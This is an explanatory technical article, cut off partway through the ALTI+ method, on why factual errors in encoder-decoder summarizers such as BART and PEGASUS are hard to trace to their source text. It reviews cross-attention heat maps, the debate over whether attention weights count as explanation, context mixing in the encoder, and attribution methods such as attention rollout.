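# Why Errors in Encoder-Decoder Summaries Are Hard to Trace to the Source Text

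## How an encoder-decoder summarizer works and what tracing an error means

An encoder-decoder model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that turns one text into another. The encoder converts the input text into a list of vectors (long rows of numbers), and the decoder writes the output from those vectors and the words it has already written. Engineers first used the design mainly for machine translation and then for summarization, which turns a document into a few sentences about it. The summaries are usually fluent but sometimes false. Someone who finds a false summary will want to know which words of the document led to it, but the model keeps no record of this. Its vectors carry no labels for where their contents came from, and at each step the decoder produces only a list of probabilities for the next word.

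### From document to summary

Most current models of this kind are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Software first splits the document into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of encoder layers, six in the original transformer. Each layer first applies self-attention, which updates each vector using information from all the others in the document. It then applies a small feed-forward network to each vector separately.

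Self-attention works by matching. Learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ fits the key of $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each position sum to one, and the output for that position is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one is called a head and has its own matrices. After a few layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from many other words, which is called context mixing.

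The decoder has its own stack of layers and produces one token at a time. The tokens it has already produced form the summary prefix. Each decoder layer first applies self-attention over the prefix, with a mask that hides later positions. It then applies cross-attention, which uses the same formula but takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's final vectors. Cross-attention produces a weighted mix of the encoded document. Finally, the layer applies a feed-forward network.

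A residual connection around each of these steps adds the step's result to the vector that entered it instead of replacing that vector. The decoder's final vector is therefore a running sum, which combines contributions from the prefix, the document and the network's trained parameters without keeping them separate. A last operation, called a softmax, converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the decoder again.

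Written out, the probability of a whole summary $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a document $x$, is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. The simplest way to write a summary is to take the most probable token each time; beam search, the more common choice for summarizers, keeps several candidate prefixes alive and compares them. Either way, every factor depends on both the document and the prefix, and nothing in the formula fixes how much it depends on each. A token can have a high probability that would have been just as high with no document at all. And a wrong token, once written, becomes part of the evidence for all the tokens after it.

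### Copying, rewording and the standard models

An extractive summarizer copies fragments of the document, so every part of its output can be traced to a place in the source. An abstractive summarizer may use new words, which is riskier. *FEQA*, a 2020 paper on testing summaries with questions, found that extractive summaries were largely faithful, meaning that they say only what the source supports, and that factual errors were more common in summary sentences that shared less wording with the document.

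Translation also produces new words, but a bilingual reader can often match each output word to its counterpart in the input. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, point out that summarization lacks this correspondence because it must distill a document into a few facts. One of their example summaries is about a man and a child killed by a light aircraft on a beach in Portugal. The abridged article they print mentions "a young girl", a small recreational plane, and a beach south-west of Lisbon. A reader can see where "Portugal" comes from, but no single word in those lines is its counterpart.

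Three families of abstractive model recur in research on this subject, all from 2019. Each learns first from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from pairs of documents and summaries (fine-tuning). They differ mainly in the pretraining exercise:

- BART, from Facebook AI, repairs damaged text. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to restore the original. The large version has twelve encoder and twelve decoder layers.
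- PEGASUS practises something closer to summarizing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences that overlapped heavily with the rest of the document and trained the model to generate them from what was left.
- T5, from Google, treats every language task as text in, text out. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, dropped 15% of the input tokens and trained the model to supply the missing stretches.

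Researchers usually fine-tune and test these models on two news datasets. CNN/DailyMail pairs about 313,000 articles with the bullet points that the two publishers ran beside them. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with a single sentence each. That sentence is the article's own introduction, which Narayan and his co-authors separated from the text below it. The figures here are theirs:

| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
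|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

The gap also appears in ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the human summary. On CNN/DailyMail, taking the first three sentences of an article scores 40.4, and BART scores 44.2. On XSum, the same method scores 16.3, and BART scores 45.1. The models adapt to their training data. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BART and PEGASUS mostly copy stretches of text on CNN/DailyMail and paraphrase on XSum. Unlike some earlier summarizers, though, neither model has an explicit copy operation. Even when a sentence matches the source word for word, the model generated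 it token by token, so an observer can only infer the copying by comparing the two texts.

### Where these models stand in 2026

BART and PEGASUS had the best published scores when they appeared, but they are no longer the state of the art. Decoder-only language models, the type behind the large chatbots, have taken over most general-purpose work, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still rates encoder-decoders competitive on tasks where the output is a constrained rewrite of the input, including abstractive summarization. Researchers also still use them in experiments. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) tested a length-control method on T5 with both news datasets, and *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of turning structured data into text, included T5 and the newer T5Gemma 2 alongside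 much larger decoder-only systems.

Encoder-decoder models are still being developed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with about 150 million to 8 billion parameters for *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*. The decoder-only models made better use of computing power in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoders matched or beat them on various tasks and ran more efficiently. T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder with up to 4 billion parameters in each half, followed in December 2025.

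A decoder-only model has no separate encoder. It processes the document and the summary prefix as one sequence, with a single self-attention operation covering both. This affects tracing in two ways. First, a document token's vector can usually draw only on the tokens before it, a restriction that Raffel and colleagues call unnecessarily limiting for tasks with a fixed input. Second, the attention weights sum to one across the document and prefix together, so more weight on the prefix leaves less for the document. In a standard encoder-decoder, the cross-attention weights cover only the document and sum to one even at a step where the document hardly matters. T5Gemma 2 (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) keeps an encoder but merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one jointly weighted step, which lowered average quality by about 0.3 points.

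### Two kinds of hallucination

In summarization research, a hallucination is summary content that the source does not support. The field's current division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic kinds goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). For that paper, three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in four systems' summaries of 500 XSum articles and in the human reference summaries. Between 73% and 79% of the system summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked.

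Unsupported detail also appeared in 77% of the human references. Each XSum reference is the introduction to a news story, which often gives facts that the rest of the story does not repeat. A model trained on XSum therefore learns from examples in which unsupported detail is normal. The journalists' additions were presumably true, whereas over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. All four systems predate BART and PEGASUS, so these percentages are weak evidence of a current summarizer's error rate.

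Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the usual definitions of two kinds of hallucination in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. For example, BART summarized a story about coral reefs and credited the research to the journal *Science*, though nothing in the story supported this.

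Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic from extrinsic errors by where the information came from, rather than by whether it contradicts the article. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarizing an article that named him only as a candidate. They count this as intrinsic because the model built it from terms in the article, although the article merely fails to confirm it. They describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones where the model ignores the source material entirely. But the annotators saw only the texts, so they could establish that "2016" appears nowhere in an article, not that the model ignored the article when it wrote "2016". The definition by contradiction is safer because a reader can apply it without a theory of what happened inside the network.

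### Three questions in one

"Where did this come from?" sounds like a single question. Take an invented article:

> Staff at Aldermere library found the basement under water on Monday. The flood ruined about 300 books. Firefighters spent six hours pumping out the building. The library, in Kent, will reopen on Friday.

Suppose a summarizer writes: "Firefighters have tackled a blaze at a library in Kent." The false word is "blaze".

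No passage in the source supports the summary's claim. The sentences about water and the flood contradict it, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination.

Tracing an error can also mean finding which input tokens influenced it. Here the error was probably influenced by "Firefighters", which appears in a true sentence in the source. If we delete that sentence and run the model again, the summary might well mention neither firefighters nor a blaze. If we delete the sentence but hold the prefix "Firefighters have tackled a" fixed, the probability of "blaze" might barely change, because the prefix already contains "Firefighters". Both are reasonable measurements of influence. They disagree because the source word affected "blaze" through the prefix, by leading the model to write "Firefighters" several steps earlier.

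Tracing an error can also mean finding what in training made the word likely. In this case, that would be the many news summaries in which firefighters tackle a blaze, perhaps often enough for the model to have memorized the phrase. Searching the article would not reveal those summaries.

The answers can also differ when a word is correct. The last sentence of the article supports "Kent" and is the right one to cite, but a model whose training data mentioned Aldermere might write "Kent" even if that sentence were deleted.

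*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) names two of these. Corroborative attribution finds evidence that supports a sentence, and the same evidence would serve whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution concerns whether the output would have changed if some source had been missing from the training data. Influence from the input fits neither label, since it depends on the model but concerns the document being summarized. It is also the hardest to determine for a summarizer. Researchers developed most explanation methods for classifiers, and *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) lists how summarizers differ. They make a long series of choices from a huge vocabulary, their encoder and decoder interact in complex ways, and pretraining makes it hard to separate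 prior knowledge from what the document supplied.

### A convincing explanation and an accurate one

Suppose a tool highlights "Firefighters" in the library article as the cause of "blaze". Most people would accept that at once because of what they know about firefighters, and they would be just as confident if the tool had used no information from the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Much of the literature also uses "faithfulness" this way, but "fidelity" is clearer because it avoids confusion with faithful summaries. An explanation's fidelity is independent of the summary's faithfulness, so a tool can accurately explain how a model produced a false summary.

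Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot measure an explanation's fidelity to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with an explanation tool does not establish fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model used.

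A better test is to erase the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. But this assumes that each token contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how reliable a method is for a given model and kind of input. They hold attention weights to the same standard, though some researchers had treated these as an explanation built into the model. Vaswani and colleagues had suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", a claim that Jacovi and Goldberg think must also be tested.

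## What cross-attention weights show about the source of a word

Cross-attention is the decoder's only access to the document, so its weights are the obvious place to look for the source of a summary word. For head $h$ in decoder layer $\ell$, the weights at step $t$ are

$$\alpha_t^{(\ell,h)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t^{(\ell,h)}\, K^{(\ell,h)\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the decoder's query, the rows of $K$ are the encoder's keys, and $d$ is their length, as in self-attention. Each document token gets one weight.

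Cross-attention weights look like a record of sources. If a summarizer writes "Kent" while a head gives 0.8 of its weight to "Kent" in the last sentence of the library article, a reader would naturally take that sentence as the source. Researchers have long used cross-attention in translation to work out which word translates which, and the same reading is still used for summaries. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a tool for clinical summaries that pools the attention from each generated token to the source. The tool uses the pooled attention to identify the source sentences behind each summary sentence and to estimate how well the source supports it. However, it works with large multimodal language models rather than encoder-decoder summarizers.

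A cross-attention weight of 0.8 means only that 80% of the mixture in one head, at one step, came from the value vector at one position. We cannot tell from the weight what information that vector held after encoding, or what the later layers did with the mixture.

### Thousands of weights, one heat map

There are also a great many of these weights. The large version of BART has sixteen heads in each of its twelve decoder layers, so it computes 192 separate lists of weights for every token it writes. A sixty-token summary involves 11,520 lists, each as long as the document. Nobody can read that, so every heat map shows either a few chosen heads or an average over some set $S$ of layers and heads:

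$$\bar{\alpha}_t = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in S} \alpha_t^{(\ell,h)}$$

Averaging the weights across heads can mislead. Suppose that, just before the summarizer writes "blaze", one head puts nearly all its weight on "Firefighters" and another puts nearly all its weight on "flood". The average shows about half the weight on each word, a pattern that neither head had. Some heat maps also combine weights from different steps. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, added up a head's weights over the whole summary to see what it favoured. This is a sensible way to study a head, but the resulting picture doesn't show the weights for any particular summary word.

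The source word with the largest cross-attention weight can differ between layers. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, identified the source word that had the largest weight in each head when BART generated a word. In the top layers, this was often the word that BART was about to write. In the lower layers, it was more often an important word that BART was not using at that step, or the first token of the document. A heat map from a top layer therefore suggests copying, while one from a bottom layer at the same step suggests a general survey of the topic.

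Cao and Wang also changed the weights by blocking some heads from attending to source tokens outside a chosen set. They added minus infinity to those tokens' scores before the softmax. When the set contained the words that matched the human summary, ROUGE-1 improved, most of all when they masked 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer. The gains from masking heads one at a time did not add up to the gain from masking them all, which suggests that the heads do not select content independently.

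In practice nobody has the human summary in advance, so a second model was trained to predict the important words. With its predictions as the mask, BART's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 44.19 to 45.54. On XSum, where summaries reword the source heavily, ROUGE-2 (the same measure for word pairs) rose only from 22.30 to 22.31.

This is good evidence that cross-attention affects what a summary covers, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. Three judges compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated the masked version more informative in 36.0% of ratings and less informative in 19.3%. On faithfulness, they called 82.7% of comparisons a tie. Steering the model toward the right words did little to prevent false statements about them. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes this as the typical summarization error, in which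 the model attends to the correct source tokens and then distorts them.

### Heads that seem to have a job

Individual heads may be easier to interpret than averages. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed early attempt to find out. Its summarizer, trained on CNN/DailyMail, had four encoder and four decoder layers with eight heads per layer. BART and PEGASUS soon replaced models of its generation. Unlike them, the 2019 summarizer had an explicit copy mechanism, in which one cross-attention head, the copy head, supplied the probabilities for copying each source word into the summary.

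Some heads did appear to specialize. One decoder head highlighted place names, for example in an article about which British cities have the most rats. To check that they had not cherry-picked their examples, Baan and colleagues ran 1,000 articles through the model and measured how much weight each head gave to different parts of speech, to names, and to neighbouring tokens. Names made up about 10% of the tokens in an article, and the most specialized heads gave them about 30% of their weight, leaving about 70% for other tokens. Preferences for position were much stronger. At least five decoder heads put their largest weight on or next to the word being generated at least 70% of the time.

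They then switched off one head at a time. Switching off the copy head made a statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1, but switching off any other head, including the one that highlighted places, did not.

The location head may have an effect that ROUGE-1 doesn't detect, because ROUGE-1 scores the summary as a whole. If removing the head occasionally changed "Birmingham" to "Newcastle", those summaries would be badly wrong, but the average score would hardly move. Redundancy could also hide an effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same work, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a lot.

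Pruning at least partly addresses the second problem, because it removes many heads together. Baan and colleagues gave each encoder self-attention head and each cross-attention head an adjustable gate, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Training closed 34 of the 64 gates, 20 in the encoder and 14 in cross-attention, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The location head was among those removed, while all the heads that tracked relative position stayed. But the model was still training as its heads were removed, so it could have adapted to their loss. The result therefore shows that a summarizer can work without a location head, but not that the original model made no use of the one it had.

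A second training run, identical except for its random starting values, produced no location head. The two models had nearly the same average ROUGE-1, 38.76 and 38.81, but their scores on individual articles differed by an average of eight points. So anyone who works out what the heads of one summarizer do may have to repeat the analysis when its developers retrain it.

### Sharper weights

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even a specialized head spreads some weight over the entire document. Baan and colleagues tried replacing it with sparsemax, which picks the list of non-negative numbers summing to one that lies closest to the raw scores $z$:

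$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of all such lists. For raw scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, because it assigns low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

Sparsemax replaced softmax in every layer except the top decoder layer, where using it in the copy head roughly halved the ROUGE score. In the encoder, 97% of the weights became zero with almost no loss of quality. Heads focused more tightly on particular kinds of word, and nine of them now made a significant difference when removed. But pruning removed 43 of the 64 heads, compared with 34 before, which suggests that not every head had become more important. All eight heads in the top decoder layer survived, but only three of the other 24 cross-attention heads did. Pruning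 removed most of the heads that specialized in names or parts of speech, and one of the few encoder heads left attended almost exclusively to the word "the". Although sparsemax made the heat maps tidier, some of them could still come from heads that the model did not need.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about whether attention weights explain a model's output concerns classifiers, which assign a label to a text. It began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Most of the paper's experiments used a recurrent network that read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. An attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer used that average to choose the label.

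"Attention is not Explanation" starts from the premise that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. It compares the weights with gradients (how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector) and with the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 for film reviews. Agreement rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processed every word separately.

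"Attention is not Explanation" reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. It tested this by shuffling the weights at random, and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost unchanged. The search often succeeded. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". A heat map of those weights would suggest that "waste" was responsible for the prediction, but an alternative set of weights that favoured "was" produced the same prediction. One exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital records. Changing its weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record are enough to determine the answer.

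Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test: whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, leaving aside whether those vectors still correspond to words. They set weights to zero from the largest down, rescaled the rest, and counted how many they had to remove before the label changed. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the label. Ranking the vectors by gradient generally changed the label after fewer removals. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the label first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models with no encoder, labels changed much sooner and attention did about as well as gradients. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler encoder, and suggests that much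 of the problem arises before the attention layer, when the encoder spreads information across positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the real weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted theirs by hand, separately for each text. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many different weightings give the same answer. They also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one.

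They proposed four tests of their own:

- Fix all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifiers did almost as well this way (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could not settle anything about attention.
- Retrain with different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For one class in the diabetes data they varied a great deal, which made the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found less remarkable.
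- Train a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. This worked, but the weights could not move as far from the originals as hand-inserted ones.
- Give the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from the second model.

The last result is the strongest point in attention's favour, since it shows that the trained weights pick out words that are useful for the task, although on one medical dataset the second model's weights worked just as well. But a word can be useful for the task even if this model did not rely on it, and fidelity concerns only what the model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, concluding that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or an accurate one. They add that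 their second models should worry anyone looking for a single accurate explanation in the weights. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the weights are not arbitrary but do not identify a unique cause.

### From classifiers to text generation

None of these three papers tested a model that generates text. Jain and Wallace left such models for future work, and Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too crude for them. A classifier with five labels gives the same output despite a lot of interference, while very slight interference might change the output of a model that selects from tens of thousands of words.

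Attention probably matters more in generation than in classification. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the attention layer in a single-text classifier is only a gate that scales each word up or down independently of everything else. In translation, the weights also depend on what the decoder has written so far. In their experiments, shuffling the trained weights lowered a film-review classifier's accuracy by 5.1 points from 90.7%, but lowered a translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 29.7 points from 31.3.

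Later work supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train a second model like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not make its attention weights diverge from the first model's. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) inserted importance scores from other explanation methods into translation models. This often helped in the encoder, but replacing the cross-attention weights frequently caused large drops in translation quality.

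Vashishth and colleagues show that a translation model needs sensible cross-attention. That could be true even if the largest weight doesn't mark the source of each word, so their conclusion that attention is interpretable in tasks like these goes too far.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether changing a model's attention weights changes the word it produces. Their German-to-English model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When they moved the attention to "alle" ("everyone") and left none on "verfügbar", the model still produced "accessible". They then tried three changes on every word in the test set: shuffling the weights, making them equal, and removing the largest. They altered one step at a time so that no change affected later words.

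At least one of three alternative sets of attention weights left the output unchanged for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", and for 21% of content words. The true figures must be higher, because the test covered only three of infinitely many alternatives. Serrano and Smith's warning also matters less here than it might seem, because in a vocabulary of 50,000 words an unchanged word is quite informative, even though a changed one reveals little.

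The 21% is an average over words with very different survival rates. "Bit" survived in 88% of its occurrences, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%. These words tend to finish stock phrases ("a little bit", "of course", "United States"), so the model probably predicted them mostly from the preceding words. An invented "blaze" after "Firefighters have tackled a" is similarly predictable. Cross-attention may therefore be least informative for some of the words whose origin we most want to explain. The model still needed some information from the source, because when Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, no content word survived and the comma was the only function word that did.

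The percentages come from a recurrent model with a single attention layer, so they do not carry over to BART. If anything, that model was easier to trace, because it had only one list of weights per step and there was no need to choose which head to examine.

### A comparison in speech models

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely cross-attention matches an independent estimate of influence in transformer-style encoder-decoders. The models turn recorded speech into text, in the same language or in translation, and the largest has 878 million parameters.

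To estimate influence, they hid random parts of the recording's spectrogram (a chart of its frequencies over time) 20,000 times per recording and measured how much the probabilities for each output token changed. The parts whose removal changed the probabilities most received the highest scores, and these scores form a saliency map. They made a second map by blanking out the encoder's output vectors instead. The encoder mixes information between positions, which could explain why attention fails to match the input. If mixing were the only reason, attention should match the encoder-output map almost perfectly.

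The table gives the correlation between each map and the cross-attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model and task | Map of the input | Map of the encoder output |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, English transcription | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 474 million, English transcription | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 474 million, English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.66 |
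| 474 million, Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 474 million, Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Papi and colleagues report that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations read as shares, which overstates how much attention explains. Squaring the correlations, the usual way to convert them to shares, shows that attention accounts for roughly 24% to 40% of the variation in the input map and 27% to 57% in the encoder-output map.

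The gap between the two columns is an estimate of how much the encoder's mixing obscures. The disagreement that remains in the right-hand column must have another cause, since those scores concern the same vectors that cross-attention reads. The saliency maps are also estimates, and their errors may account for some of the disagreement, but Papi and colleagues checked them by deleting the parts of the recording that each method ranked highest. On a scale where 100 is best, the full map scored 91.3, a version reduced to the same coarse time steps as attention scored 52.9, and attention scored 41.2. Attention weights, however, take almost no extra computation. The smallest model transcribed the test set in about two and a half minutes, while computing its saliency maps took about 27 hours.

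Averaging attention heads also raised their correlation with the input map. In the last layer of the smallest model, single heads had correlations between 0.32 and 0.52, while the average of all eight reached 0.59. The first two layers stayed below 0.2 even after averaging. For someone who has only attention weights, an average over the later layers is therefore a better choice than one striking head, at least in speech.

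It is uncertain how much of this applies to summarizers. They use the same cross-attention formula and the same mixing in the encoder, so there is no reason to expect their weights to be a complete record when those of a speech model are not. The correlations may differ, however. Transcription is about the easiest case for tracing, because nearly every output word has its own short stretch of audio, in the same order. The correlations were lower for translation than for transcription in both languages, and a summary usually departs further from its source than a translation does. A lower figure for summarizers is therefore a reasonable guess, but Papi and colleagues did not test summarization, even of speech.

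## How source words are blended on their way through the layers

Each cross-attention weight applies to one of the encoder's output vectors, and heat maps label that vector with the word that entered the encoder at the same position. Context mixing makes that label misleading. When the decoder attends to the seventh output vector, for example, it draws on information from other words as well as the seventh.

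Suppose a source has just two words, "Kent" and "library". After encoding, the first output vector draws equally on both words, and the second draws 40% on "Kent" and 60% on "library". The decoder attends to the two outputs with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. To get each word's share, we multiply the weights by the table of shares:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.49 & 0.51\end{pmatrix}$$

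A heat map would give "Kent" nine times the weight of "library", although "library" contributed slightly more. If "Kent" had made up 80% of the first output instead of 50%, its share would have been 0.76 and the map would have been roughly right. The accuracy of a cross-attention map therefore depends on how much of each word the encoder keeps in that word's own position.

### How much of a word stays in its own vector

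Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT, a much-studied model that consists of an encoder alone. They calculated how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ responds to a tiny change in each input vector $x_i$, and converted the responses to shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

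After the first layer, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and final layer. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

They also trained a linear map to turn final vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. The closest match was the right token 93% of the time. This is compatible with the position's own token having a share of about a tenth. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would be less than 2% each, and the position's own token had about six times that. A vector can therefore consist mostly of context and still be recognizable. But even when position 7 still identifies word 7, the decoder may not have used word 7 when it attended there.

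The mixing was mostly local. On average, a token's nearest neighbours contributed the most at every layer, although distant words contributed more in the later layers. A heat map that highlights the wrong word may therefore still highlight the right phrase, which would help a reader who only needs to find the sentence.

### From attention weights to contributions

The matrix product in the two-word example extends to any number of layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, built a method on it called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the resulting matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

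$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Rollout was tested on a six-layer model that had to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Replacing each input token in turn with a blank gave an independent measure of its importance. This measure had a correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a small version of BERT that rated film reviews, however, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.13.

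Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, and it ignores the length of the vectors that attention mixes. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a head sums terms $\alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing, so they proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$.

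The group's *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to the residual connection and to layer normalization, a rescaling step that keeps vectors at a steady size. It estimates how much of each vector in BERT comes from other positions in a single layer. Attention weights alone give 97.1% on average, and rollout's equal split gives 48.6%, while the full method gives 18.8%.

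These modest differences per layer become large over the whole encoder. A vector that keeps 81% of its own material in each of twelve layers ends with about 8% of the original, while one that keeps 94% ends with about 48%. Both figures ignore material that returns from other positions.

### ALTI+ step by step

ALTI+ is the most complete method of this family for encoder-decoders. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced the original method, ALTI, for encoders, and *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to translation models as ALTI+.

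The calculation begins by splitting the output of each self-attention block into one vector per input position:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon$$

$T_i(x_j)$ is everything that position $j$ contributes to position $i$ through all the heads, and $\epsilon$ collects constant terms. The residual connection counts towards $T_i(x_i)$, the position's contribution to itself. The split is exact even with layer normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. For a given input, that standard deviation is a single number, so we can divide each term by it separately.

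The next step turns the vectors into shares. A vector close to the output counts as a large contribution, and one far away counts as a small one. Distance here is Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which we write with a subscript 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

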